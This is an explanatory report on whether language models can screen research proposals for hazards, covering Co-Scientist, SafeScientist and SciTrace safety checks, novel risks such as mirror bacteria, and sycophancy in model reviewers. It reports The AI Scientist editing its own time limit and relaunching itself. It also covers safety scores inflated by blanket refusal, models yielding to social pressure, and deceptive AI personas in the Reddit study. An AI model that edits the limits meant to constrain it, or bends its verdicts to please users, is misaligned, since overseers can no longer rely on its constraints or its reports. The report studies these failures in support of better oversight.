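| Users don't know about the study | Consent is missing, so the plan needs a waiver and perhaps a way to tell users afterwards | The team might be able to use volunteers |
| AI comments appear to come from people | This breaks the forum's rules | Users may stop trusting each other, even if no AI ever replied to them |
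| One account claims to be a rape survivor | Deception needs a justification | A real survivor might confide in the account or rely on its story |
| A model guesses personal traits | The privacy section must cover sensitive data | Each post is public, but the combined profile may reveal something the user kept private |
| Anyone on the forum can take part | Some users may be children, so rules on parental permission may apply | Some users may be in distress, and nobody is responsible for helping them |
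| The study finds out which arguments work | The Common Rule would tell an American committee to ignore later misuse | The results could help someone run a covert influence campaign |

A rule check would have found many reasons to stop and ask questions. It might also have found that the rest of the plan contradicted one of the prompts, in which the team falsely told its model that users had given informed consent. A screening model could have compared the two and quoted the conflicting passages, but only if the team had submitted its prompts, which many committees would not think to ask for.

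The judgement is harder because the researchers had reasons for their design. They argued that people would behave differently if they knew about the experiment, and that platforms need to know how persuasive AI is before malicious users find out. They also said a person checked every comment before posting it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting to live users. That method is much safer, but it can't show whether someone changes their mind in a real exchange. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether learning this justifies experimenting on people without their consent. Inventing a rape survivor is harder to defend, because the team could have tested personalised arguments without doing so.

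This case is too well known to test a current model. A tester could put the same problems into an unfamiliar study, such as one where AI accounts give advice on a local parents' forum. A matching study would recruit volunteers, tell them that some accounts are AI, and leave out the invented life stories. The model should raise the consent problem only for the first study.

### Safety checks in Google's Co-Scientist

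AI agents also write research plans themselves, often producing many for a single goal. Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on the company's Gemini models, takes a research goal from a scientist and proposes hypotheses with experiments to test them. Some of its agents generate and improve the hypotheses, while others review them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe safety checks at three points:

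- **The goal:** the system rejects a research goal that looks unsafe before any other agent works on it.
- **Each hypothesis:** a safe goal can still lead to a dangerous experiment, so the system reviews the hypotheses too. It keeps unsafe ones out of the tournament and doesn't show them to the scientist.
- **The overall direction:** another agent summarises where the research is heading, and the system warns the user if this seems unsafe.

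The system logs its activity and gives reasons for its verdicts, so an auditor can check them later. These records are especially important for the second check, because a scientist can't object when it wrongly flags a hypothesis they never saw.

One published example shows a limit of these written reviews. Co-Scientist proposed testing an experimental compound called KIRA6 against leukaemia. According to the plan, KIRA6 had not been through clinical trials but was "significantly less risky" than a compound that still needed a full safety evaluation. The system's critique correctly named the lack of human safety data as the biggest concern, but its list of criticisms did not mention this contradiction, which a committee would want to resolve before any trial in patients.

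To test the goal check, Gottweis and colleagues gave the system 1,200 adversarial research goals, meant to expose its weaknesses, on 40 topics. In describing the test, which they call preliminary, they don't report how many goals the system rejected, its false-alarm rate, or whether people checked its verdicts. Even if the system rejected all 1,200 goals, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.25%, and only if the goals were independent and resembled those of real users. The test also covers only research goals, which are probably easier to screen than a full plan in which only one step of the method is dangerous.

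Google designed Co-Scientist so that scientists would make the final decisions, and in its laboratory studies they did. Oncologists reviewed 30 drug candidates for leukaemia, for example, and chose five to test. They chose mainly by how the drugs might work against the disease, so their approval doesn't count as a safety review.

### SafeScientist's ethical reviewer

SafeScientist is an AI research system with four safety checks. One screens the user's request, another monitors the discussion between agents, and a third checks how the agents use simulated laboratory tools. The fourth, an ethical reviewer, reads the draft paper and revises it using the ethics standards of conferences such as NeurIPS.

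Zhu and colleagues tested the ethical reviewer on 20 tasks from each of six fields: physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. On average, the revised papers scored 44.4% higher for ethics than the drafts. GPT-4o scored both versions on the researchers' own rubric, which runs from 0.5 for extremely high risk to 5 for extremely low risk.

The rubric rewards papers for describing specific safeguards, so a reviewer can raise the score by adding a paragraph about access controls, whether or not anyone would implement them. The result therefore doesn't mean that the reviewer caught 44.4% of ethical problems. The test also used finished drafts, and by that stage a real experiment would be over.

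In another test, closer to screening plans, Zhu and colleagues added a safety agent at the point where the system summarises its discussion into a research idea. Average safety scores rose from 2.3–3.1, depending on the field, to 3.9–4.1. GPT-4o again gave the scores, so these results have the same weakness.

In a small human check on GPT-4o, three people rated ten ideas each, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.80. No two people seem to have rated the same idea, so we can't tell how well they would have agreed. It is also unclear whether they were rating safety, because the published instructions asked them to judge the quality of the ideas, with attention to diversity and professional relevance.

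Refusals can make such scores look better than they are. On 20 biology tasks, SafeScientist averaged 3.30 for safety without its request screen and 4.83 with it. The screen rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and Zhu and colleagues gave every rejected task a 5. The two remaining tasks must therefore have averaged

(20 × 4.83 − 18 × 5) ÷ 2 = 3.3,

which is the same as without the screen. The whole improvement came from refusing to do the work, and a system that refused everything would have scored a perfect 5.

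All 240 research tasks in the benchmark are risky, but some are legitimate, so refusing was not always the right answer. One calls for a protocol for handling toxic beryllium dust during alloy testing, which a laboratory might need to keep its staff safe. The benchmark has no harmless tasks, so it can't measure how often the system would block ordinary research.

### SciTrace's running record of risk

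SafeScientist's checks work separately, so a warning about an idea may not reach the agent that plans the experiment. Also, a series of steps can be dangerous even if no step is dangerous on its own. SciTrace, which Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built on SafeScientist, addresses both problems.

The system tracks risk across four stages: developing the idea, running the experiment, writing the paper and reviewing it. At each stage, a language model reads the current work and all earlier warnings, then assigns one of five levels from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest so far, and certain pairs of risks raise it further. A second component reads the history of tool use before each new action and can allow the action, block it or suggest a safer one.

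In one biology task, an agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for genes linked to antibiotic resistance and then asked for a protein's predicted structure. SafeScientist approved all three steps, while SciTrace blocked the third and suggested a harmless organism instead.

Swaminathan and colleagues collected 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every action but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them (78.8%). Because GPT-4o selected the tasks, any unsafe sequence it missed would not be among the 80. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores had a correlation with human labels of about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science. The researchers acknowledge that they still need a full study with experts.

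Checking the history of tool use seems to help more than keeping the running record. With Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, 78.1% of tool actions were safe under SafeScientist. That share rose to 79.2% with only the record added, 89.7% with only the history check, and 92.5% with both.

The record could also cause problems in a long project. The overall level is the highest one recorded so far, so a mistaken warning early in the project would still count at the end. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because SciTrace used the same high-risk tasks as SafeScientist.

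Some of SciTrace's comparisons with other systems are hard to interpret. In one table, versions of Co-Scientist running on four other models rejected only 12% to 20% of dangerous tasks, which seems low for a system designed to reject unsafe goals. The same table's results for two other systems on Llama-3.1-70B exactly match SafeScientist's published results, even though SafeScientist's comparison used 20 biology tasks and each system's default model, so it is unclear which results came from new runs.

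### What a test on AI research would need

None of these three evaluations directly tests how well a model screens proposals for AI research. The closest is the information science part of the SafeScientist benchmark, which has 40 research tasks and 20 tool tasks. Those tasks may have little to do with training AI models, since the expert role that Zhu and colleagues wrote for the field specialises in network protocols, attack traffic and software dependencies.

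SciTrace did worst in this field, where it caught 9 of 14 dangerous sequences, compared with 54 of 66 in the other five fields. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance. But Swaminathan and colleagues suspect that their system did worse because it looks for patterns typical of making dangerous substances and is less suited to catching privacy violations, such as linking records from several sources to build a profile of someone. The Zurich team did something similar when it inferred users' traits from their old posts.

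A direct test could use pairs of proposals, one sound and one altered to be unsafe. In one pair, a team trains a model to insert security flaws into code. The sound version keeps the model on an isolated computer and deletes it afterwards, while the altered version makes it publicly available to download. In another pair, an agent practises booking appointments on a copy of a clinic's website in the sound version and on the live site in the altered one. Such proposals are safer to write than plans for enhancing a virus because the flaw can lie in the precautions, so the tester doesn't have to describe the dangerous method in detail.

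### When an agent departs from its plan

Even a correct verdict on a research plan covers only what the plan describes. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and university researchers, comes up with ideas for machine learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. Its experiments were harmless as described, but *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the system sometimes got around its experimenters' limits. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, so the number of running programs kept growing. In another, it saved so many copies of its work that they filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran out of time, it tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a first-hand account of the system changing a two-hour limit to four hours.

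These incidents did little damage, but no reviewer could have found them in the plan. A proposal might truthfully say that each experiment would stop after two hours, even though the agent could edit the code that enforced the limit.

An agent can also depart from its plan by mistake. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes an experiment in which the system planned to test four values of a setting but used the same one every time. It also failed to rerun the baseline, which made its new method look better than the design justified. In a safety study, a similar mistake could lead an agent to report testing a safeguard under four conditions when it tested only one.

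SafeScientist's results suggest that monitoring each action helps only somewhat. When its simulated users had good intentions, 43.3% of tool actions followed the safety rules without the monitor, and 50.0% did with it. When someone deliberately gave dangerous instructions, the monitor raised the share from 5.8% to 47.5%. Even with the monitor, at least half of the actions broke a rule in both cases.

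A more dependable approach is to put the limits where the agent can't change them. *The AI Scientist* recommends running the system in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and storage. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a newer research agent that can modify parts of its own software under such limits. Each experiment runs in a fresh, isolated environment, normally with no network connection. The agent can't see or alter the code that grades its work, and the run ends if it reaches a spending cap. If a change the system makes to itself appears to bring a suspiciously large improvement, the system holds that change for review. A person must also approve any new test the agent proposes for measuring its progress, except in autonomous mode, where three automated checks replace that approval.

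A screening model could check whether a proposal has limits like these, who can switch them off, and which mode the agent will run in. It should also check what happens when the plan changes. Ethics committees normally require researchers to submit changes for approval, while Stanford's panel checks on projects once a year. An agent could rewrite its experiment several times in an afternoon, so its developers need to specify in advance which changes will pause the run until a person has reviewed them. These should include contact with the outside world, because the Infinity Machine can undo any change to its own software but can't undo the effect of a comment that a Reddit user has already read.

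## Risks that no rule or past case describes

A committee's rules and case records come from problems somebody has already noticed, so a proposal can be dangerous in a way that neither covers. The hazard may be an old one in unfamiliar wording, a combination of steps that are harmless separately, or something nobody has described before. A model's chance of detecting the hazard probably differs a lot between these three types, so a tester should score them separately.

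### A known hazard in unfamiliar wording

A team might propose an online study in which "narrative personas offer peer support", meaning that AI accounts will tell strangers invented life stories, much as they did in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Most ethics committees have a rule about deceiving participants, but the rule only helps if the reader realises that a narrative persona is a deception. A filter that searches for the word "deception" would miss this proposal, just as the filter in the bioRxiv study excluded any paper without a listed term. Retrieval of past cases works better because it compares meanings, but it may return old marketing studies if the proposal is full of marketing vocabulary. A reader using trained judgement can also go wrong by accepting the team's friendly description of the study.

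The breadth of a model's training text should help most here, because it covers the jargon of far more fields than the members of a small committee know. The small model that Thorne and colleagues tested apparently worked out what unexplained acronyms meant. That made it miss a planted flaw, but the same ability would help it recognise a deception under another name. This is fairly easy to test by rewriting a proposal with a known hazard in another field's vocabulary and checking whether the model still flags the hazard.

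### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a team studying fuel poverty wants to link half-hourly electricity readings for each building with public property records. Even if each source is harmless alone, the combined data could show burglars which expensive houses are empty on weekday afternoons.

A rule checker would find the licence and privacy terms of each dataset in order, and no single word in the proposal is alarming. Retrieval would find past cases that resemble one half of the project or the other, but perhaps none that resembles the whole. For example, *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, a tool for AI developers that retrieves incident reports whose embeddings are similar to the developer's prompt. *RiskLens* instead ranks past incidents using explicit technical, operational and user-facing attributes of the new product. In principle, that could connect the electricity study with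 a fitness app that revealed when people were away from home, although the topics have little in common.

Trained judgement fails when a risk comes from combining two things and no reviewer knows enough about both. A model may know both and can check many combinations, but a proposal with 20 elements contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, nearly all of them harmless, so even a small error rate would produce a long list of false alarms. One part of a dangerous combination may also be in another laboratory's work, which the proposal never mentions.

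### A hazard nobody has described

No specific rule covers a hazard that nobody has thought of, though a broad one might. The Common Rule's requirement that risks be reasonable applies to any danger to participants, but it doesn't help a reviewer identify the danger. Nobody would know which words to put in a word filter. Retrieving past cases may even do harm, because the system always returns the nearest cases it has, and a committee could be falsely reassured if those studies went well.

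When no rule or past case describes a risk, whoever reads the proposal has to work out what the research could do from how it works. A model may have learned the necessary facts in training but not the conclusion, and training on past failures may not carry over to new risks. Existing filters have trouble even with documented failures. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety filters and content moderation systems would have prevented publicly reported failures of AI applications, and found a significant gap in protection.

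### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the ability to do so is at least a decade away. Its 38 authors warn that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, escape many natural predators, and spread like an invasive species. Most were sceptical at first, and some had worked towards creating mirror cells.

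*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, remembers that everybody thought mirror bacteria were "cool". According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Funders in China and Europe supported related work.

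Scientists had already described the hazard in 1992, writing in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and urging researchers to consider this before starting. The Harvard Origins of Life Initiative's *Building a parallel universe* (2010) gave a new ice age as the worst case. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told Ornes that synthetic biologists hadn't seriously weighed the early warnings because mirror microbes seemed far beyond the state of the science. So by 2019 this was mostly a case of separate advances combining and an early warning being forgotten. It could have counted as a hazard nobody had described only in 1992 or before.

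A reviewer in 2019 would have needed to know several things that belonged to different fields:

- Chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules while synthetic biologists were learning to build cells from non-living parts. Glass says neither group appreciated how far the other had got.
- The immune system's first steps in detecting an invader depend on the handedness of molecules. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the workshop.
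- Some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version might find food outside the laboratory.
- Someone could later remove any safeguards that the designers had built into the organism.

Asking "what would stop this organism if it got out?" leads to most of these risks, but asking only one expert might not have been enough to identify them. The immunologist Timothy Hand wasn't worried when he first heard about mirror life in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps, where the body has to detect the organism before it makes antibodies.

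A model that had read widely in all these fields would have known the relevant facts and the 1992 warning, but it would also have read many other warnings that came to nothing. The case against mirror bacteria took years to build. A funder, Open Philanthropy, began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019 to study biosecurity risks, including this one. Esvelt took the concern to Relman in 2022, and from late 2023 a group of experts tried to refute it. A first reading of a grant application could not replace that work, but a model could realistically have raised a useful flag, such as "nobody has checked whether an immune system would detect this, so ask an immunologist and an ecologist before funding it".

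Some scientists doubt the danger because certain sugars exist in both mirror-image forms and immune systems recognise both. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that among things that might harm humanity, mirror bacteria are "about position 382 on my list". A tester who treats mirror bacteria as a correct answer is relying on a judgement that most, but not all, of the experts who have spoken publicly seem to share.

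### What paper reviews show about attention

Researchers have measured what models pay attention to when nobody tells them what to look for. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared model and expert reviews of 676 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference. An earlier version of the study, *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (2025), reports that ICLR had rejected all the papers, and gives detailed results for eight models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model had to write a critical review listing strengths and weaknesses. Another model then labelled every point by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by the aspect it concerned.

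The table shows how well three models matched the experts on the aspects they criticised. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity).

| Aspect criticised | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Impact | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Novelty | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

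The models rarely criticised a paper for lack of novelty, though experts often did. The models did praise novelty, with an F1 score of 0.66. They also paid little attention to whether the paper dealt properly with earlier research. Shin and colleagues think models need outside information, such as comparable earlier papers, to do better.

The 0.95 for validity doesn't show that the models found the same problems as the experts, because the comparison covers only the labels. A model gets credit for criticising validity even if its criticism is unrelated to the expert's. If experts criticised validity in 90% of the papers, a program that did so for every paper would also score about 0.95. The models behaved a little like such a program, since they listed a fairly constant number of points whatever the paper contained. All the papers had been rejected, but GPT-4o, which recommended rejection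 most often, did so for only 28% of them, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for fewer than 1%.

This result applies only partly to hazards. The researchers started from 243 items in nine sets of guidelines, including 21 ethics questions, but their final scheme has no category for harm or ethics, so the study can't show whether models overlook risks. Novelty in a paper review also has a different meaning, which is that earlier work doesn't already contain the idea. Models screening for hazards probably do share the tendency to examine what is on the page and neglect what requires comparison with the outside world. A model that treats originality purely as a strength could have read the 2019 mirror-cell proposal much as the workshop did. Asking directly about harm might fix some of this, but the study didn't try other prompts. The models it tested are also old by late 2026.

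### Tests of foresight

Other researchers have asked models directly about the harms of new technology. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) had models read descriptions of AI technologies and list negative impacts, and reported that the lists generally scored high for coherence, granularity, relevance and plausibility. A follow-up, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), found signs that the large models of the time produced a biased range of impacts. Smaller models that the researchers trained on news articles, such as Mistral-7B, gave answers of similar quality and greater variety.

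Neither result shows that models can foresee harms, because that would require checking the predictions against what happened later. Scoring predictions for plausibility may even penalise the most valuable ones. Glass's first reaction to the mirror-life argument in 2024 was "This can't be real", and a rater who reacted the same way would have given a low score to a model's correct warning. A model can learn about a wider range of harms from news articles, but only harms that journalists have already noticed.

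Better numerical evidence exists for a related task, predicting which of two AI research ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models can pick up research intuition by reading far more papers than any person could. Its system was right 77% of the time on the test set and 63.6% on new, unpublished ideas, where guessing would give 50%. This is some evidence that broad reading helps. The lower score on unpublished ideas suggests that novelty makes the task harder, though the two sets may differ in other ways. Predicting whether an idea will work is also a different skill from predicting whom it could hurt. And the system only had to choose between two options, while a hazard reviewer has to identify the possible harms without being given options.

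No published test seems to have measured how often a model finds a hazard before experts recognise it, or how many false alarms it raises.

### A test with hazards recognised after training

An institution or developer could run such a test itself:

1. Choose a model and find out when its training data ends. Turn off web search.
2. Collect hazards that experts recognised only after that date, and record when anyone first described each one. Mirror bacteria would have two very different dates, 1992 and 2024.
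3. Find the original proposals or grant summaries, since an invented proposal may make the hazard too easy to spot.
4. Remove later knowledge, such as names that people coined afterwards, citations and dates. The review instructions need the same treatment. The 2026 US policy mentions mirror organisms, so pasting it into the prompt would give the answer away.
5. Add harmless proposals from the same fields and years. Experts who don't know which are which should rate how new each proposal is, so that the two groups match.
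6. Allow the model three flags per proposal, and require each flag to explain how the harm would come about.
7. Have experts who don't know which reader wrote each flag compare it with the recognised hazard. They should also check flags on the harmless proposals before counting them as false alarms.

Leaked knowledge can severely distort the result. Suppose a test has 20 hazards, and the model can find 30% of those that were not in its training data. If 8 of the 20 were in the training data after all and the model recognises all 8, it will find about 8 + 0.3 × 12 = 11.6 hazards, or 58%, nearly twice the 30% that reflects its foresight. Leaks can also reduce false alarms, since a model trained on several later papers about a project, none of which mentions any harm, can guess that the project was harmless.

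Web searches limited to pages from before a given date can still reveal what happened later, which improves models' scores on forecasting tests. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 questions with known answers and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page directly gave the answer. Some pages had changed since publication, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. On 93 questions from 2025, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had a *Brier score* of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that strongly suggested or gave the answer. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better and always answering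 50% gives 0.25. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or saved copies of the web from the right date.

Telling the model to forget doesn't work well either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. This closed just 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events they had probably read about and their scores on events after their training. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models scored about the same on questions from after both models' training.

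A tester also cannot find the leak by reading the model's reasoning. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning almost never mentioned later facts, yet they had larger gaps than the other models. The instruction worked worst on politics and world affairs, which Li and colleagues attribute to heavy news coverage. By the same logic, a famous hazard such as mirror bacteria would be among the worst test cases. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds that larger models memorise more, so testers need to take the most care with the strongest models.

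The newest models also have the fewest hazards usable for testing, because their training ended so recently. A tester could use an older open model, but the result would be weaker evidence about the one the committee wants to buy. The sample will be small either way. If a model finds 10 of 20 hazards, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The institution could instead run the model on current proposals, seal the dated flags, and open them in five years. This is slower but avoids leaks altogether.

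### Why flagging everything new doesn't help

If the test counted only yes-or-no flags, a model that flagged every new idea would never miss a new hazard. Suppose an office using this model receives 100 unusually original proposals a year and one of them is dangerous. The office would get one correct flag and 99 false alarms, and careful researchers with original ideas would wait longest. The test includes harmless proposals of equal novelty to expose this strategy. If the harmless half were routine work, the model would get a perfect score just by telling new ideas from old ones.

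Flagging a proposal as new would also give the committee no useful information. Everyone at the 2019 workshop knew that mirror bacteria were new and liked them for that reason. They needed someone to explain how the novelty could cause harm. Flagging new ideas would also miss the electricity study, because its methods are all familiar.

### Committees miss new risks too

Defenders of model screening can fairly object that people do no better. The ethicists at the 2019 workshop don't seem to have stopped the idea, and the funders didn't either. It would be unreasonable to reject a model for missing a hazard that every committee would also have missed. A fair test therefore gives the same proposals to two committees, only one of which sees the model's flags. This is awkward to run because people, like models, can't forget hazards they already know about from the news. The committee members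 would have to be people who haven't heard of the hazards, which again favours using obscure ones.

The objection supports using a model as an additional reader. Even with low sensitivity, the model could be worth having if its flags occasionally lead a committee to phone an immunologist and are few enough that people keep reading them. But the objection doesn't support letting a proposal skip closer review because the model found nothing. People's record on new hazards is poor, but nobody has measured whether a model's is better. People can also keep worrying about something after the meeting ends, as Esvelt did for several years, while a screening model normally stops assessing a proposal once it gives a result.

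## How authors can sway a model's verdict

A model that can recognise a hazard may still approve a hazardous proposal because it is generally too lenient, because the authors write persuasively, or because they have hidden instructions to the model in the document. Most of the evidence comes from reviews of finished AI papers, where the task is to judge quality rather than harm. No published experiment seems to have measured any of these effects on real ethics applications.

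### Generous ratings without any pressure

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate 1,441 papers submitted to two AI conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The researchers told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each score. The model still gave the papers an average of 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers.

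Human reviewers gave 168 of the ICLR papers an average of about 6. The model gave 95 of these an 8, 47 a 6, and 26 a lower score. ICLR's scale had no 7 that year, so the smallest possible increase from a 6 was to an 8, which makes the result look a little worse than it is.

The model overrated weak papers most. Papers that people rated 3.5 on average got about 6.0 from the model, and papers that people rated 7.5 got about 7.2, so a 4-point gap shrank to about 1.2. The model also gave at least 5 to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected (95.8%). Nearly all accepted papers get at least 5 from human reviewers, and some rejected papers probably do too, but a model that scores 96% of rejected papers that high is of little use for telling which papers reviewers would reject.

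A stricter prompt made high scores much rarer but barely increased the share of low ones. When Zhu, Xiong and colleagues told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on a top committee, the share of ICLR papers that got an 8 fell from 50% to 7%. But the share that got less than a 6 rose only from 18% to 20%, because most of the papers that had scored 8 now scored 6.

Other models also score papers too highly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model scores for 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. The average score was 4.3 from people, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from each of the open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62, so a higher cut-off would partly correct for its inflated scores. The other two models rated rejected papers about as highly as accepted ones, so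 no cut-off would separate the two groups.

GPT-5's comments were more useful than its scores. They covered 46% of the essential concerns that human reviewers raised and 12% of the minor ones, but they were much longer than human reviews. An ethics office would do better to read the concerns a model raises and ignore its overall rating.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Some of this leniency may come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person whose text it reads. Developers usually train models partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

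Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes a model agree more often with a user's mistake. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, their result becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^β,

where β measures how strongly the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with some false claim 30% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 7, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 3 to 2. If β is 2, the new odds are 3/7 × (3/2)² ≈ 0.96, so the model now agrees about 49% of the time. A mild preference among raters has added 19 percentage points. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at first, the same training would have raised this to about 2%. The effect is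 therefore largest on questions where the model was unsure to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues had real reward models score answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on approval can therefore also reduce sycophancy if raters reward corrections.

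### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. Each model judged whether an action was wrong, then answered again after a user replied. They compared this second answer with the one the model gave when there was no user reply, since models sometimes change their answer anyway.

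Different kinds of pressure worked on different models. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge that stated no opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the challenge. Neither had any effect on Claude Opus 5. A single sycophancy score would hide these differences, so an office should test a model with the kinds of reply its own applicants send.

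As the formula predicts, pressure had far more effect where a model's own answers were divided. Stating the opposite opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its answers had been most divided. Ethics committees spend most of their time on cases like these. The stories come with consensus answers, but Huang and Zhang didn't treat these as correct. They measured only whether verdicts changed, so some of the changes may have been reasonable.

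Newer models aren't necessarily less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave users more considerations for their views than against them, and this imbalance showed no trend over time. The imbalance is a rough measure of sycophancy, because some views deserve more support than opposition. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

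In the test closest to ethics screening, *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about a dementia care intervention that risked deceiving patients, using five prompts with increasing social pressure. The study scored each answer on seven criteria, such as whether it mentioned the deception and suggested honest alternatives.

| Model | Least pressure | Fourth level | Most pressure |
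|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

All four models could recognise the ethical problems, since they named most of them when there was little pressure. At the highest level of pressure, Mistral Large mostly just helped carry out the plan. This is a good reason for the committee to write the prompt itself and to keep the applicants' cover letter out of it.

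Instructing a model to put accuracy first can also help. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for a preferred answer. The eight models tended to give in, but when told to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive instead. An ethics office can tolerate that coldness, though it would be a serious fault in a companion app.

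### When the same content gets a different verdict

Authors can influence a model through their writing style, without any conversation. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in a confident and a hedged style, with the same scientific content. Six models then reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. The table shows results for four of the models.

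| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Some of these changes are variation between runs, so the difference between the last two columns is a better guide to the effect of style. It ranges from about 5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini to 18 for Claude. Rewrites that imitated native and non-native English made much less difference, and none of the six models showed a significant preference.

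Hedging lowered scores more than confident wording raised them. All six models scored the hedged versions significantly below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The hedged versions were quite extreme, with about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals. A slightly lower score may sometimes be fair, since "appears safe" is a weaker claim than "is safe".

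This would penalise candour in a proposal. A model that screens for hazards could also penalise candour by flagging only the proposals that mention them. If two teams plan identical interviews and only one writes that they may distress some participants, the model may flag only that team's proposal.

An author's claimed credentials can also sway a model's verdict. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine older models 252 ICLR papers with invented author details. When they changed only the university, every model favoured highly ranked institutions. For papers that ICLR had rejected, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the version from the prestigious university a higher score in 26.9% of comparisons and the other version a higher score in 7.6%, with ties in the rest. Papers also scored higher when the author was said to have 100 publications at top venues rather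 than none. In one review, Gemini raised a concern about resources only because the author was listed at the University of Lagos.

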